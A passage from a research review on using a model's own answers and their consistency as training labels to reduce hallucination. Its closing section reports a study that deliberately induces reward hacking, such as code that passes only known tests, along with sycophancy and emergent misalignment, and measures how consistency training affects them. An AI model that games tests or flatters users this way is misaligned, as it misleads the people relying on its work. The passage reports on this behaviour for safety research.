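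The default correction, a majority vote, worked here without the collapse that such votes can cause in language models. One likely reason is that each frame is a new picture of the car and so adds evidence, whereas ten samples of a language model's answer to the same question add no new evidence about the bridge. The self-driving labels came from the LIDAR model, so they are an outside check on the camera model.

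### Repairing a voice assistant

AutoNLU, the Facebook system described earlier, is an early example of an update loop for a language product, although it selected requests by low confidence rather than contradiction. Sethi and colleagues counted the failures it found automatically, mainly by checking whether the assistant had replied with an error message. A task can fail even when the model has understood the request, so the fourfold gain over random sampling does not directly measure how many more model errors AutoNLU found.

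After people had labelled the errors, a program looked for the cause of each one. It first checked whether the label conflicted with a hand-written rule, then whether the training data contained the same request with a different label. If it did and the model was at least 90% confident, the program reported a probable labelling error. If the request was missing from the training data, the program flagged the model as needing more examples. In one case, users said "play baby shark" 57 times and the model classified the request as music instead of media. Nothing in the training data matched the request, so the program generated similar ones to train on.

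Training on such variations raised accuracy on 1,207 failed requests from 5.5% to 70.6%. Copying each failed request into the training data five times raised it to 95.8%. But the test used the same requests, so a model could score well by memorising them. On a random sample of live requests, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 95.0% with the variations and 95.4% with the copies. Accuracy on a separate crowd-sourced test fell by less than one point. The linguists who used AutoNLU wanted a person to review the generated examples, because some were nonsensical or had the wrong label.

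### Checking answers by running code

A program can supply the outside check when the answer is something it can compute. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add this kind of check to the majority vote of Zuo and colleagues. The model writes 64 responses to a maths problem, as before. A second language model then turns each response into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. A response passes if the program's output matches the response's final answer. The pseudo-label is the answer a with the most weighted votes:

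votes(a) = Σ wᵢ over the responses that give a, where wᵢ = ω if response i passed and 1 if it did not

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary majority vote. If ω is 5, a response that passes the check counts as five votes and any other response counts as one. Suppose seven of ten responses give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. If two of the three pass and none of the seven do, the right answer wins by 11 votes to 7. If the checker also passes one of the seven by mistake, the two answers tie at 11 votes.

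The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, including a breakdown of MATH-500 by difficulty.

| Test | Before training | Trained on plain votes | Trained on checked votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| MATH-500, level 2 | 33.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| MATH-500, level 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| MATH-500, level 4 | 32.5% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
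| MATH-500, level 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |

Checking made almost no difference on the easiest problems, where the majority was usually right already. Liao and colleagues report that the relative gain grows with difficulty, but from level 3 to level 5 the gain stays at about two points, and the relative gain grows only because the scores are lower. The largest gain, five points on AIME, amounts to one or two of that test's 30 problems. Checked votes beat plain votes in all 15 combinations of five models and three tests, but often by less than the variation between runs. The largest of the five models had only 4 billion weights.

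Running the code accounts for about half of the AIME gain. When the second model judged the responses without running anything, accuracy reached 18.3%. The checker judged only about 73% of this model's responses correctly, and fewer than 40% of those it passed were right. Its verdicts were still useful on problems where very few responses are right, but its errors explain why discarding every response that failed the check worked less well than giving extra votes to those that passed.

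A more exact checker helped much more. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, training on plain votes lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, but accuracy rose to 78.5% when a logic solver checked the responses.

The year the bridge opened can't be calculated, but a program could check it by searching the city's records. Liao and colleagues name retrieval as a possible extension, but they tested only maths and logic.

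### Mixing true labels with self-made ones

When no program can check the answers, a developer can collect true labels for a few questions and use the model's own labels for the rest. *TraPO* (2025) rewards responses for matching the true answer on labelled questions and the model's majority answer on the others. The labelled questions are meant to keep training tied to correct answers. The paper reports that training with 10% of the labels gave reasoning performance close to that of fully supervised training.

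True labels can also train a judge. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) uses a small labelled set to train a classifier to recognise correct reasoning, then uses the classifier to select which of the model's answers to unlabelled questions are good enough to train on. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) combine scores from an existing language model, used as the judge, with rewards from true answers. They report absolute gains of 5% to 10% on several reasoning tests, provided the judge is strong. The true answers made the judge's scores more stable, and the judge improved the model's results on related tasks.

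Without true labels, a filter can only check whether a model's answers agree. He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, kept the model's reasoning on questions where its sampled answers mostly agreed and used it as worked examples. This improved results slightly on two sets of maths problems and worsened them on a third. Their filter also keeps errors that the model makes consistently, because the answers agree on those too.

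A true label changes training only on questions where the majority answer is wrong. In the earlier vote on the bridge, 1928 won by seven responses to three. The true label would give each 1928 response −0.3 and each 1932 response +0.7, so training would push towards 1932, the right year. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) therefore proposes choosing, during reinforcement learning, which questions should get a true label.

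If all ten responses give 1928, even a correct label has no effect in this kind of training, because every response scores 0. To correct a stable error, the developer has to show the model the right answer, for example by fine-tuning on it.

Active learning aimed directly at hallucination is rarer. *Hallucination Diversity-Aware Active Learning for Text Summarization* (2024) selects one document per round for 100 rounds, because checking a summary for hallucinations is much harder than labelling names or categories. The experiments used the dataset's existing summaries in place of human labelling, so they did not capture the fatigue or hesitation over hard cases that a person might have.

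### When the labeller is wrong or doesn't answer

Real labellers make mistakes, and the harm depends on which answers they check. Suppose a labeller is right 90% of the time and the developer accepts every label. Among the 220 flagged answers, the developer corrects 108 errors and spoils 10 right answers, a net gain of 98. Among the 780 unflagged answers, the developer corrects 72 errors and spoils 70 right answers, a net gain of only two, because the labeller is hardly more accurate than those answers already were.

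A second label helps a great deal. If the first label disagrees with the model, the developer can ask another labeller and change the answer only when both labellers agree. About 150 of the 780 unflagged answers would need a second label. If the second labeller is also right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the first, this process would correct about 65 errors and make at most seven right answers wrong.

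Liang, Pan and colleagues (2026) follow a similar policy in *WeVisOne-VL*, a report on an image-recognition model from the Chinese company Tencent. When the model's output differs from a label, they investigate and change the label only if a review finds it wrong. Cases that nobody can resolve stay out of the training data.

Disagreement can expose a labeller's errors as well as a model's, as AutoNLU's check for conflicting labels did. Sethi and colleagues say such conflicts are common partly because requests that the model got wrong tend to be hard for people too. Also, outside contractors labelled the live requests while linguists supervised the training data, and the written guidelines often lagged behind changes to the set of labels.

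A system can also send a suspicious label back to the person who gave it. Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Help the machine to help you*, a four-week study of students at the University of Trento. A phone app asked the students every half hour where they were, and a model learned to predict the answer from the phone's sensors. In the second and third weeks, the app challenged an answer if the model was more confident in its own prediction than in the student's answer. It sent each day's challenges together at 7 pm to avoid interrupting them.

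On most days, more than half of the challenges went unanswered. When students replied, they accepted the model's location 25% of the time. In 80% of the other replies, they repeated their original answer. The model ended up no more accurate than a version that never challenged anyone. But Bontempelli and colleagues measured accuracy against the students' own answers, so the test could have missed some improvement. Earlier work had found that challenges help most with inattentive people, and these students may have been unusually careful, since they answered only one kind of question and could earn €30 for answering enough of them.

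Language models would need a better trigger for challenges of this kind than their stated confidence, which was no better than chance in the test of Apple's model. An assistant that disputed a user's correction whenever it was confident would often be defending a hallucination.

The expertise and effort that active learning requires also keep some developers from using it. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, 49% of the practitioners who had not chosen it cited a lack of expertise, 37% expected setup to take too much work, and 32% lacked a suitable tool or didn't know of one. Only 14% doubted that it worked. People who had used it named hard cases as their biggest obstacle. Sending contradictions to reviewers could run into the same obstacle, because a rule that looks for disagreement will tend to fill the queue with hard cases.

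In 28 of the 33 recent projects in the survey, leaders or members said they would use active learning again. That figure probably overstates support, since the researchers personally invited hundreds of people who had published on the subject. Even satisfied users said they couldn't estimate the savings in advance. Thirteen of the projects stopped because the budget ran out, and ten stopped after testing the model on examples they had set aside, which a developer can't do after using every label for repairs.

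### Learning from reports that an answer is wrong

Many users who notice an error report it with a button but don't supply the right answer. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, prove how much the missing answers slow learning in an idealised setting. In this setting, a learner deploys a model from a fixed, finite class. If the model is good enough, the users accept it. Otherwise they return a question it got wrong, with or without the right answer. The learner then deploys another model from the class, and the cycle repeats.

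The number of rounds depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class, written d. To define it, picture a tree of questions in which each question has two possible answers, and each answer leads to another question. The dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path of answers matches some model in the class. With k possible answers per question, the expected number of rounds is:

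- of order d, if each report includes the right answer
- at most of order d × k × log k, if it doesn't

For some classes, no method can improve on the second bound by more than a constant factor. With 100 possible years for the bridge, k × log k is about 460, so in those classes bare reports can require hundreds of times as many rounds. A report that 1928 is wrong still leaves 99 possible years. For true-or-false questions, the two kinds of report are equivalent, because learning that "true" is wrong reveals the answer.

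In the proof for reports with answers, suppose the deployed model gives 1928 and a user corrects it to 1932. Among the models in the class that fit every earlier correction, those that answer 1928 and those that answer 1932 can't both still have dimension d, because placing the bridge question above their two trees would make a tree of depth d + 1. At least one of the groups must therefore have a lower dimension. Braverman and colleagues show that the learner can choose its models so that the group with the right answer has a lower dimension at least half the time. The dimension then falls by at least one every two rounds on average, which gives about 2d rounds in all.

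This argument depends on the reports being symmetric, meaning that the choice of question would be the same if the deployed model and the correct one swapped places. Picking at random among the questions where the two differ satisfies this. Suppose exactly one of 100 bridges is a drawbridge, and each model in the class names one bridge as the drawbridge. If users only report that the named bridge isn't the drawbridge, the learner may need 99 rounds. If they report one of the two bridges the model misjudges at random, each report has a 50% chance of revealing the drawbridge. Real users probably break the symmetry assumption, since they are more likely to report an absurd answer than a plausible one.

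The theory also assumes that the learner can always move to a model that fits every earlier correction. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, because a new correction can undo an old one.

Most importantly for contradictions, the process ends when the reports stop, and by then the model need only be acceptable to whoever is reporting. A contradiction detector stops reporting once the model's answers no longer conflict. In the 1,000-answer example, that could happen with all 80 stable errors still in place.

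## Have these methods reduced hallucinations?

Several of these training methods have lowered hallucination rates in tests that check answers against outside facts. Part of the reduction usually came from models answering fewer questions or including fewer facts in each answer, so a lower rate doesn't show that users get more correct information.

### Four outcomes that papers often merge

A paper may report reduced hallucination because its model contradicted itself less, made more correct claims, abstained more often or made fewer claims. In the bridge example, a model that gives the wrong year, 1928, every time no longer contradicts itself. A model that switches to the correct year, 1932, makes one more correct claim. A model abstains if it replies "I don't know" when asked for the year. It makes fewer claims if it writes a page about the bridge and leaves the year out.

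Suppose an assistant writes a page about the bridge that makes 20 claims, 6 of them wrong. Two updates each cut the share of wrong claims to 10%.

| | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 14 | 6 | 30% |
| After an update that shortens the page | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| After an update that corrects the page | 18 | 2 | 10% |

The shorter page has five fewer wrong claims and five fewer right ones. Both updates would get the same score in a paper that reported only the last column.

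Some benchmarks count the share of texts that contain at least one hallucination, which favours short texts even more. A model can lower this rate by writing less, without becoming more accurate. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, 33% of texts with 20 claims contain an error, compared with 18% of texts with 10 claims.

### Checking a picture's description with short questions

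In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and write text. These models often contradict themselves. For example, a model may mention a potted plant in a long description and then answer "No" when asked whether the picture contains one. The short answer is usually right. In a hand check of 100 short answers from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, "No" was correct 94% of the time for objects, 80% for attributes such as colour, and 77% for relations such as which object is in front.

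The model writes three descriptions of each picture. A program extracts the objects they mention and asks the same model about each one, for example "Is there a knife in the image?" When two descriptions differ in the number of "No" answers, the one with fewer becomes the preferred description in a training pair. Han and colleagues also made pairs from answers to questions about pictures. For these pairs, GPT-4 extracted the claims, but the model itself still checked them.

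They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one. For each pair, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred text and y⁻ is the rejected one. p is the probability that the model in training gives a text, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. The loss has no term for the number of correct facts in a text. A description with three objects and zero "No" answers therefore ranks above one with twenty objects and a single "No".

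The table shows hallucination rates before and after training. AMBER and Object HalBench measure the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object. MMHal-Bench has 96 harder questions about pictures, and GPT-4 grades the answers.

| Model | AMBER | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 36.4% → 10.3% | 53.6% → 4.7% | 51.0% → 44.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 49.5% → 32.4% | 17.3% → 4.9% | 43.8% → 36.5% |
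| LLaVA-LLaMA3-8B | 30.3% → 23.5% | 12.1% → 7.7% | 49.0% → 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.6% → 25.2% | 15.1% → 11.5% | 39.6% → 36.5% |

The oldest model improved the most, and Qwen2.5-VL, which was the strongest on several of the tests before training, improved little. Each improvement on MMHal-Bench amounts to three to seven questions. The size of LLaVA-v1.5's gain on AMBER is uncertain because the paper gives the model's starting rate as 36.4% in some tables and 29.4% in others.

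On AMBER, the share of a picture's objects that LLaVA-v1.5's descriptions covered fell only slightly, from 51.4% to 50.2%, while LLaVA-NeXT's share fell from 63.1% to 59.7%. Shorter descriptions don't explain the whole improvement. After training, LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions at 80% of the maximum length contained hallucinations less often than its descriptions at 40% of that length did before training.

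Training lowered LLaVA-v1.5's accuracy at judging relations between objects from 73.9% to 64.5%. The model seems to have started saying "No" too readily, since it rejected 86.8% of the false relations, up from 60.2%, but only 54.5% of its rejections were right, down from 72.0%. The same tendency would raise its score on AMBER's questions about whether an object is present, because the correct answer to all of them is "No".

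Some versions of the method increased hallucinations. Training only on the question-and-answer pairs raised the AMBER hallucination rate from 29.4% to 33.6%. Adding attributes and relations to the checks on descriptions raised the rate from 12.5% to 15.2%, probably because the model's short answers about attributes and relations are less reliable. After training, the model still misread text in pictures. It gave the price of a parking meter as $7.23 an hour, when the correct price was $4 and the untrained model had said $4.20.

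Another version required the preferred description to make at least as many claims as the rejected one. Coverage rose from 51.0% to 57.8%, and the hallucination rate fell from 36.4% to 25.9%. The model named more of the objects present and invented fewer, so this version is better evidence that a model's own labels can increase correct information, although Han and colleagues favored the version with the lower hallucination rate.

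RLAIF-V, an earlier method that used labels from a larger model, did better on the broader questions in MMHal-Bench, lowering LLaVA-v1.5's hallucination rate to 32.3%, compared with 44.8% for self-made labels. On AMBER, self-made labels did better, with a rate of 10.3% compared with 16.4% for RLAIF-V.

These results may not carry over to facts that a model has to recall, because a model answering a short question about a picture can check the picture again.

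### Rewarding facts the model repeats

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested recalled facts in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They wanted to avoid human labels because checking facts by hand is slow. They cite a report that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check each biography.

Tian and colleagues had language models write several biographies of the same person or several answers to the same medical question. GPT-3.5 split each text into single claims and turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A language model answered each question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The text with the higher average score was the preferred one in each DPO pair. For comparison, they made a second set of pairs with FactScore, which checks each claim against Wikipedia.

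The test covered 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were absent from training. FactScore counted the right and wrong facts in each response, and the table gives the average counts. "Before" refers to the model after ordinary fine-tuning on the sampled responses, without any ranking.

| | Biographies, right / wrong | Medical answers, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B before | 13.8 / 12.2 | 10.8 / 6.3 |
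| Trained on model confidence | 10.6 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Trained on Wikipedia checks | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.9 / 4.5 |
| Llama-2-7B before | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Trained on model confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |
| Trained on Wikipedia checks | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |

Training on confidence removed about three-quarters of the errors in Llama-1's biographies, but also nearly a quarter of the correct facts. The biographies then had about half as many claims. In medical answers, correct facts and errors both increased, and the share of claims that were correct barely changed.

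Tian and colleagues used confidence scores from Llama-1 even when training Llama-2, so only the Llama-1 results test whether a model can improve by training on labels it made itself. Llama-2-Chat, a version tuned for conversation, was also trained with Llama-1's scores. After training, its biographies contained more correct facts (20.9, up from 19.0) and fewer wrong ones (4.8, down from 6.4), while its medical answers contained a few more of both. The tables give no error ranges.

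Averaging the scores favours short texts. If confidence matches the chance of being right, a biography with two claims at 0.9 scores higher than one with ten claims at 0.8, although the longer one contains about eight correct facts and the shorter one about two. But the Wikipedia score is also an average, and training on it increased the number of correct facts in all four comparisons with the "before" rows, so the source of the label matters too. A likely reason is that true facts the model recalls unreliably get low confidence scores but count as correct when checked against Wikipedia.

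FactScore produced the Wikipedia labels and also scored the test, so a model could have learned to raise its score without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check the Llama-1 model trained on Wikipedia labels. The checkers found that the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. Tian and colleagues report no human check of the model trained on confidence labels, but its test score was independent of its labels.

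Later work has used both kinds of label. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) applies DPO to preferences based on a model's evaluation of its own answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead adds true-or-false labels to ordinary preference data, because raters may prefer a false response.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

If a model's sampled answers disagree about the year a bridge opened, developers can train it to abstain without finding the correct year. SE-Tuning does this by using semantic entropy to divide training questions into those the model can probably answer correctly and those it probably can't, then training it to abstain on the second group.

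*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) compares SE-Tuning with three other methods. R-Tuning makes the same division as SE-Tuning but uses true answers to do it. GRPO-SE uses SE-Tuning's data but trains by reinforcement learning. FISCORE, the paper's own method, draws ten answers, groups them by meaning and has the model mark each one "sure" or "unsure". The model earns a reward for "sure" if at least five of the ten answers share the marked answer's meaning, and for "unsure" otherwise. The table shows the share of questions that Llama3-8B-Instruct answered correctly. The training questions all came from Pararel.

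| | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48.8% | 68.4% | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| R-Tuning | 40.5% | 26.3% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| SE-Tuning | 45.9% | 24.0% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| GRPO-SE | 35.1% | 47.3% | 13.0% | 46.4% |
| FISCORE | 59.4% | 61.7% | 21.7% | 52.4% |

SE-Tuning lowered the model's accuracy on Pararel by only about three points. On the other three datasets, the model lost most of its correct answers because it abstained on many questions it could have answered. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern on TriviaQA, where its accuracy fell from 51.7% to 10.7%. R-Tuning did almost as badly with true answers, so the model-generated labels were not the main cause. Reinforcement learning on SE-Tuning's data preserved more correct answers on the unfamiliar datasets.

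An and Xu scored answers by string matching, which can reject a valid answer if its wording is not on the accepted list, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. This would affect scores both before and after training, so it is unlikely to explain a 44-point drop on TriviaQA.

FISCORE kept more correct answers than the other methods on the three unfamiliar sets, but it also rewards the model for matching the true answer. An and Xu added this reward because a model could otherwise earn the full confidence reward by always giving the same wrong answer and marking it "sure". FISCORE's results therefore don't show how well disagreement among samples works without outside labels.

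Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, fine-tuned models without using known correct answers. They used the average log-probability of the words in a model's most likely answer to detect doubt, without checking for contradictions. They trained each model to say "I'm not sure" on the questions where this average was lowest and to repeat its own answer on the rest. The test had 700 questions about people and things that did not appear in training, and a separate model, Gemma-2-27B, judged the answers.

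After training, 16.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were wrong, down from 44.5%, but the model answered only 38% of the questions. If the untrained model answered all of them, wrong answers per 100 questions fell from about 45 to 6, and right answers from about 55 to 32. Qwen3-4B answered only 9% of the questions after training. Across six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between their labels and labels based on true answers. However, they trained each version only once, and failing to detect a difference doesn't prove the two kinds of label are equally good.

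In the control experiments, training a model on its own answers to every question, with no abstention, changed the hallucination rate by between −4.1 and +3.3 points across the six models. Training harder on the answers to low-confidence questions didn't help either. The reduction therefore came from abstention rather than from self-training alone.

Confident errors remain because the inconsistency signal can't detect them. Training reinforces them, since the model is trained on its own confident wrong answers. Asaria and colleagues report that such errors made up 36% of all test items, but that figure can't describe the trained models in their main results, because none of those models answered more than about 7% of questions wrong. The figure may come from a less cautious setting.

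*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that training a model to abstain also ties it to one answer rate, whereas a developer can adjust an external confidence threshold for each use. The Apple wrapper described earlier, which refused when five samples disagreed, allows this adjustment.

### Why scoring can undo abstention

A model that abstains more often can score lower on a test. Kalai and colleagues (2025) compare Model A, which abstains whenever it is unsure, with Model B, a similar model that always guesses. If both can answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing, and B guesses right on 4 of the other 40, B has the higher accuracy, 64% to 60%, even though it gives 36 wrong answers and A gives none. If the test deducts a point for each wrong answer, A scores 60 and B scores 28.

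With a penalty of L points per error, a guess that has probability p of being right is worth

p − L × (1 − p)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and not answering scores 0, a model gains on average from answering only if its chance of being right is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold rises to 75%.

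Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured this conflict on four leading models from 2025. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and changed no weights. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The program kept the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The paper reports accuracy and the net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, so the wrong answers in the table are calculated as accuracy minus net score. All figures are per 100 questions.

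| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 |

All four models gave fewer wrong answers and had better net scores, but their accuracy also fell. A developer whose update loop tested for accuracy would reject the change and restore the earlier version. If the developer kept the change but then trained the model further to raise its accuracy, that training would reward guessing again. This conclusion follows from the incentives; the experiment did not train a model to abstain and then check whether further training undid it.

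Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can decide whether to guess or abstain based on the penalty for errors. When they told the models that only accuracy counted, the program chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose slightly for all four models. When they announced a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

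### What the evidence supports

The table compares the training studies. All used small models and measured every result against something other than the model's agreement with itself.

| Study | Who made the label | Rounds of labelling | Models | Was the test independent of the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | The model, through yes-or-no answers | One | Four vision-language models, 7–8 billion weights | Yes, separate benchmarks |
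| Tian and colleagues, confidence | Llama-1, through repeated answers | One | Llama-1 and Llama-2, 7 billion | Yes, new people and conditions checked against Wikipedia |
| Tian and colleagues, Wikipedia | A fact-checking program | One | The same | Partly, since one program did both, but people confirmed the Llama-1 gain |
| SE-Tuning, tested by An and Xu | The model, through disagreement among samples | One | Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Yes, true answers, including three unfamiliar question sets |
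| FISCORE, by An and Xu | The model's samples plus true answers | Repeated during one pass through the data | The same | Yes on the three unfamiliar sets |
| Asaria and colleagues | The model, through word probabilities | One | Six models, 1–8 billion | Yes, new subjects and a separate judge |

The evidence is strongest for methods that make models abstain more often, at least on short factual questions. Training small models on their own uncertainty taught them to abstain, and four much larger models gave fewer wrong answers with a consistency check and no training. Models that abstain more usually also give fewer correct answers, and the drop can be severe when the questions differ from those in training.

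There is also good evidence, mainly from Llama-1's biographies, that models make fewer claims after training. When the labels come from the model itself, there is much less evidence that it makes more correct claims. The main evidence is that LLaVA-v1.5 named more objects when the preferred description had to make at least as many claims as the rejected one. Deductive Closure Training also raised Llama-2's accuracy on CREAK, but that test asked the model to judge claims, and a model that judges claims better may still get facts wrong when it writes. When the labels came from Wikipedia, Llama-1 and Llama-2 stated more correct facts and made fewer errors in both biographies and medical answers.

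None of these studies tested what happens when an updated model labels the next batch of factual questions without access to the true answers. In the closest test, three rounds of filtering by Li and colleagues raised agreement on trivia much more than accuracy. That is much stronger evidence that filtering reduces contradictions than that it reduces hallucinations.

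## Does training for consistency change a model's other behaviour?

Training a model to give consistent answers can change behaviour unrelated to the facts at issue, because all its answers come from the same weights. If the model wrote the training text, that text may also contain the model's faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute by giving models a known fault and then training them for consistency. Two of the four faults usually became rarer, but sycophancy, or undue agreement with users, usually didn't.

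### Inducing a fault and retraining

Africa and Mani first fine-tuned a model to misbehave. They then had it answer new prompts and used a consistency method to turn its answers into pseudo-labels. Finally, they retrained the model on those pseudo-labels and compared how often it misbehaved before and after. The table shows the four faults and how common each was before the retraining.

| Fault | What the model first trained on | What the test counted | Average rate |
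|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Examples of cheating on low-stakes tasks | Cheating on 24 tasks, such as writing code that works only on the known test cases | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice | Harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" goes with praise | Predictions of praise from that word when the pattern is reversed | 40% |
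| Sycophancy | About 20 sums in which the user's answer is right and the model confirms it | Agreement with wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6) | 78% |

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

Africa and Mani induced each fault in five models with 7 to 20 billion weights, five times each, and once in two models with 70 billion, which makes 108 faulty models. Five of the methods they tested produce pseudo-labels:

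- Self-confidence draws three answers and keeps the one whose words have the highest average log-probability.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and one in a structured data format. It keeps the plain answer if it matches at least one of the others.
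- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its answer from 0 to 5, then trains it on the answer with the score in front.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts. One prompt is clean, and the other adds a cue that might sway the model, such as a user's wrong guess. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the prompt with the cue as it would to the clean one. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model so that its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading the prompt with the cue, match those for the clean one.

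### Which faults fell and which rose

Each cell below gives the share of runs in which the fault became rarer, followed by the average change in percentage points. The last row is a control in which the model trained on its most likely answer to each prompt, without a check for consistency. All figures are for the smaller models.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
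|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 28% (+2.2) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 61% (−3.9) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view consistency | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 36% (+2.5) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 48% (+0.1) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 60% (−2.7) | 24% (+6.0) |
| BCT | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 70% (−13.2) | 35% (+10.0) |
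| ACT | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 30% (+9.5) | 10% (+18.8) |
| Control | 70% (−7.1) | 80% (−0.8) | 40% (+1.2) | 30% (−0.7) |

Across all seven methods and models, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training is not neutral and that developers should check its effects on each kind of misbehaviour.

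The pooled figure for reward hacking depends heavily on BCT and ACT. For the five pseudo-label methods on the smaller models, reward hacking fell in 58% of runs, close to the 50% expected by chance. BCT and ACT also seem to have damaged the models. One of the paper's tables gives average MMLU scores of 26% for BCT, 28% for ACT and about 52% for the other methods. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. Models that can barely answer questions may also be unable to reward hack. But the paper's breakdown by model shows several models near chance whatever the method, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from BCT and ACT.

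The rise in sycophancy is less general than the 25% figure suggests, because runs with no change count as runs in which sycophancy didn't fall, and a model that already agrees with nearly every wrong answer has little room to get worse. The five pseudo-label methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which has only had pre-training, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average rise across all five smaller models was only about 4 points, and the base Llama model accounts for nearly all of it. Developers usually deploy tuned models, although some run consistency training before that tuning.

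Results differed again for the two largest models, with reward hacking rising in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, and emergent misalignment falling in all ten, by 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, and that training for agreement therefore reinforces the cheating. They ran each combination of model, method and fault only once and call these results exploratory.

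A separate test measured compliance with harmful requests on a scale where lower is safer. The average score rose from 0.003 before the retraining to 0.113 after it, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the appendix wrongly describes this rise as restored safety. The rise may not show that the models became more willing to do harm, because the near-zero score before retraining could also mean that they had lost the ability to give useful answers.

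### Picking the best answer or just retraining?

A consistency method could change a fault through the answers it picks. Africa and Mani analyse methods that draw k answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the chance that an answer with score s shows the fault. Then

P(the chosen answer shows the fault) = E[η(highest of the k scores)]

where E is the average over many draws. Drawing more answers tends to raise the highest score. If high-scoring answers show the fault more often, picking the highest score therefore makes the fault more common among the pseudo-labels, and drawing more answers makes this worse. If high-scoring answers show it less often, picking makes it rarer.

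Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score, and 60% of those flatter the user, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer then flatters the user 50% of the time. If the method draws three answers and picks a high-scoring one whenever there is one, it will have one to pick seven times in eight, so the chosen answer flatters the user 7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40% = 57.5% of the time.

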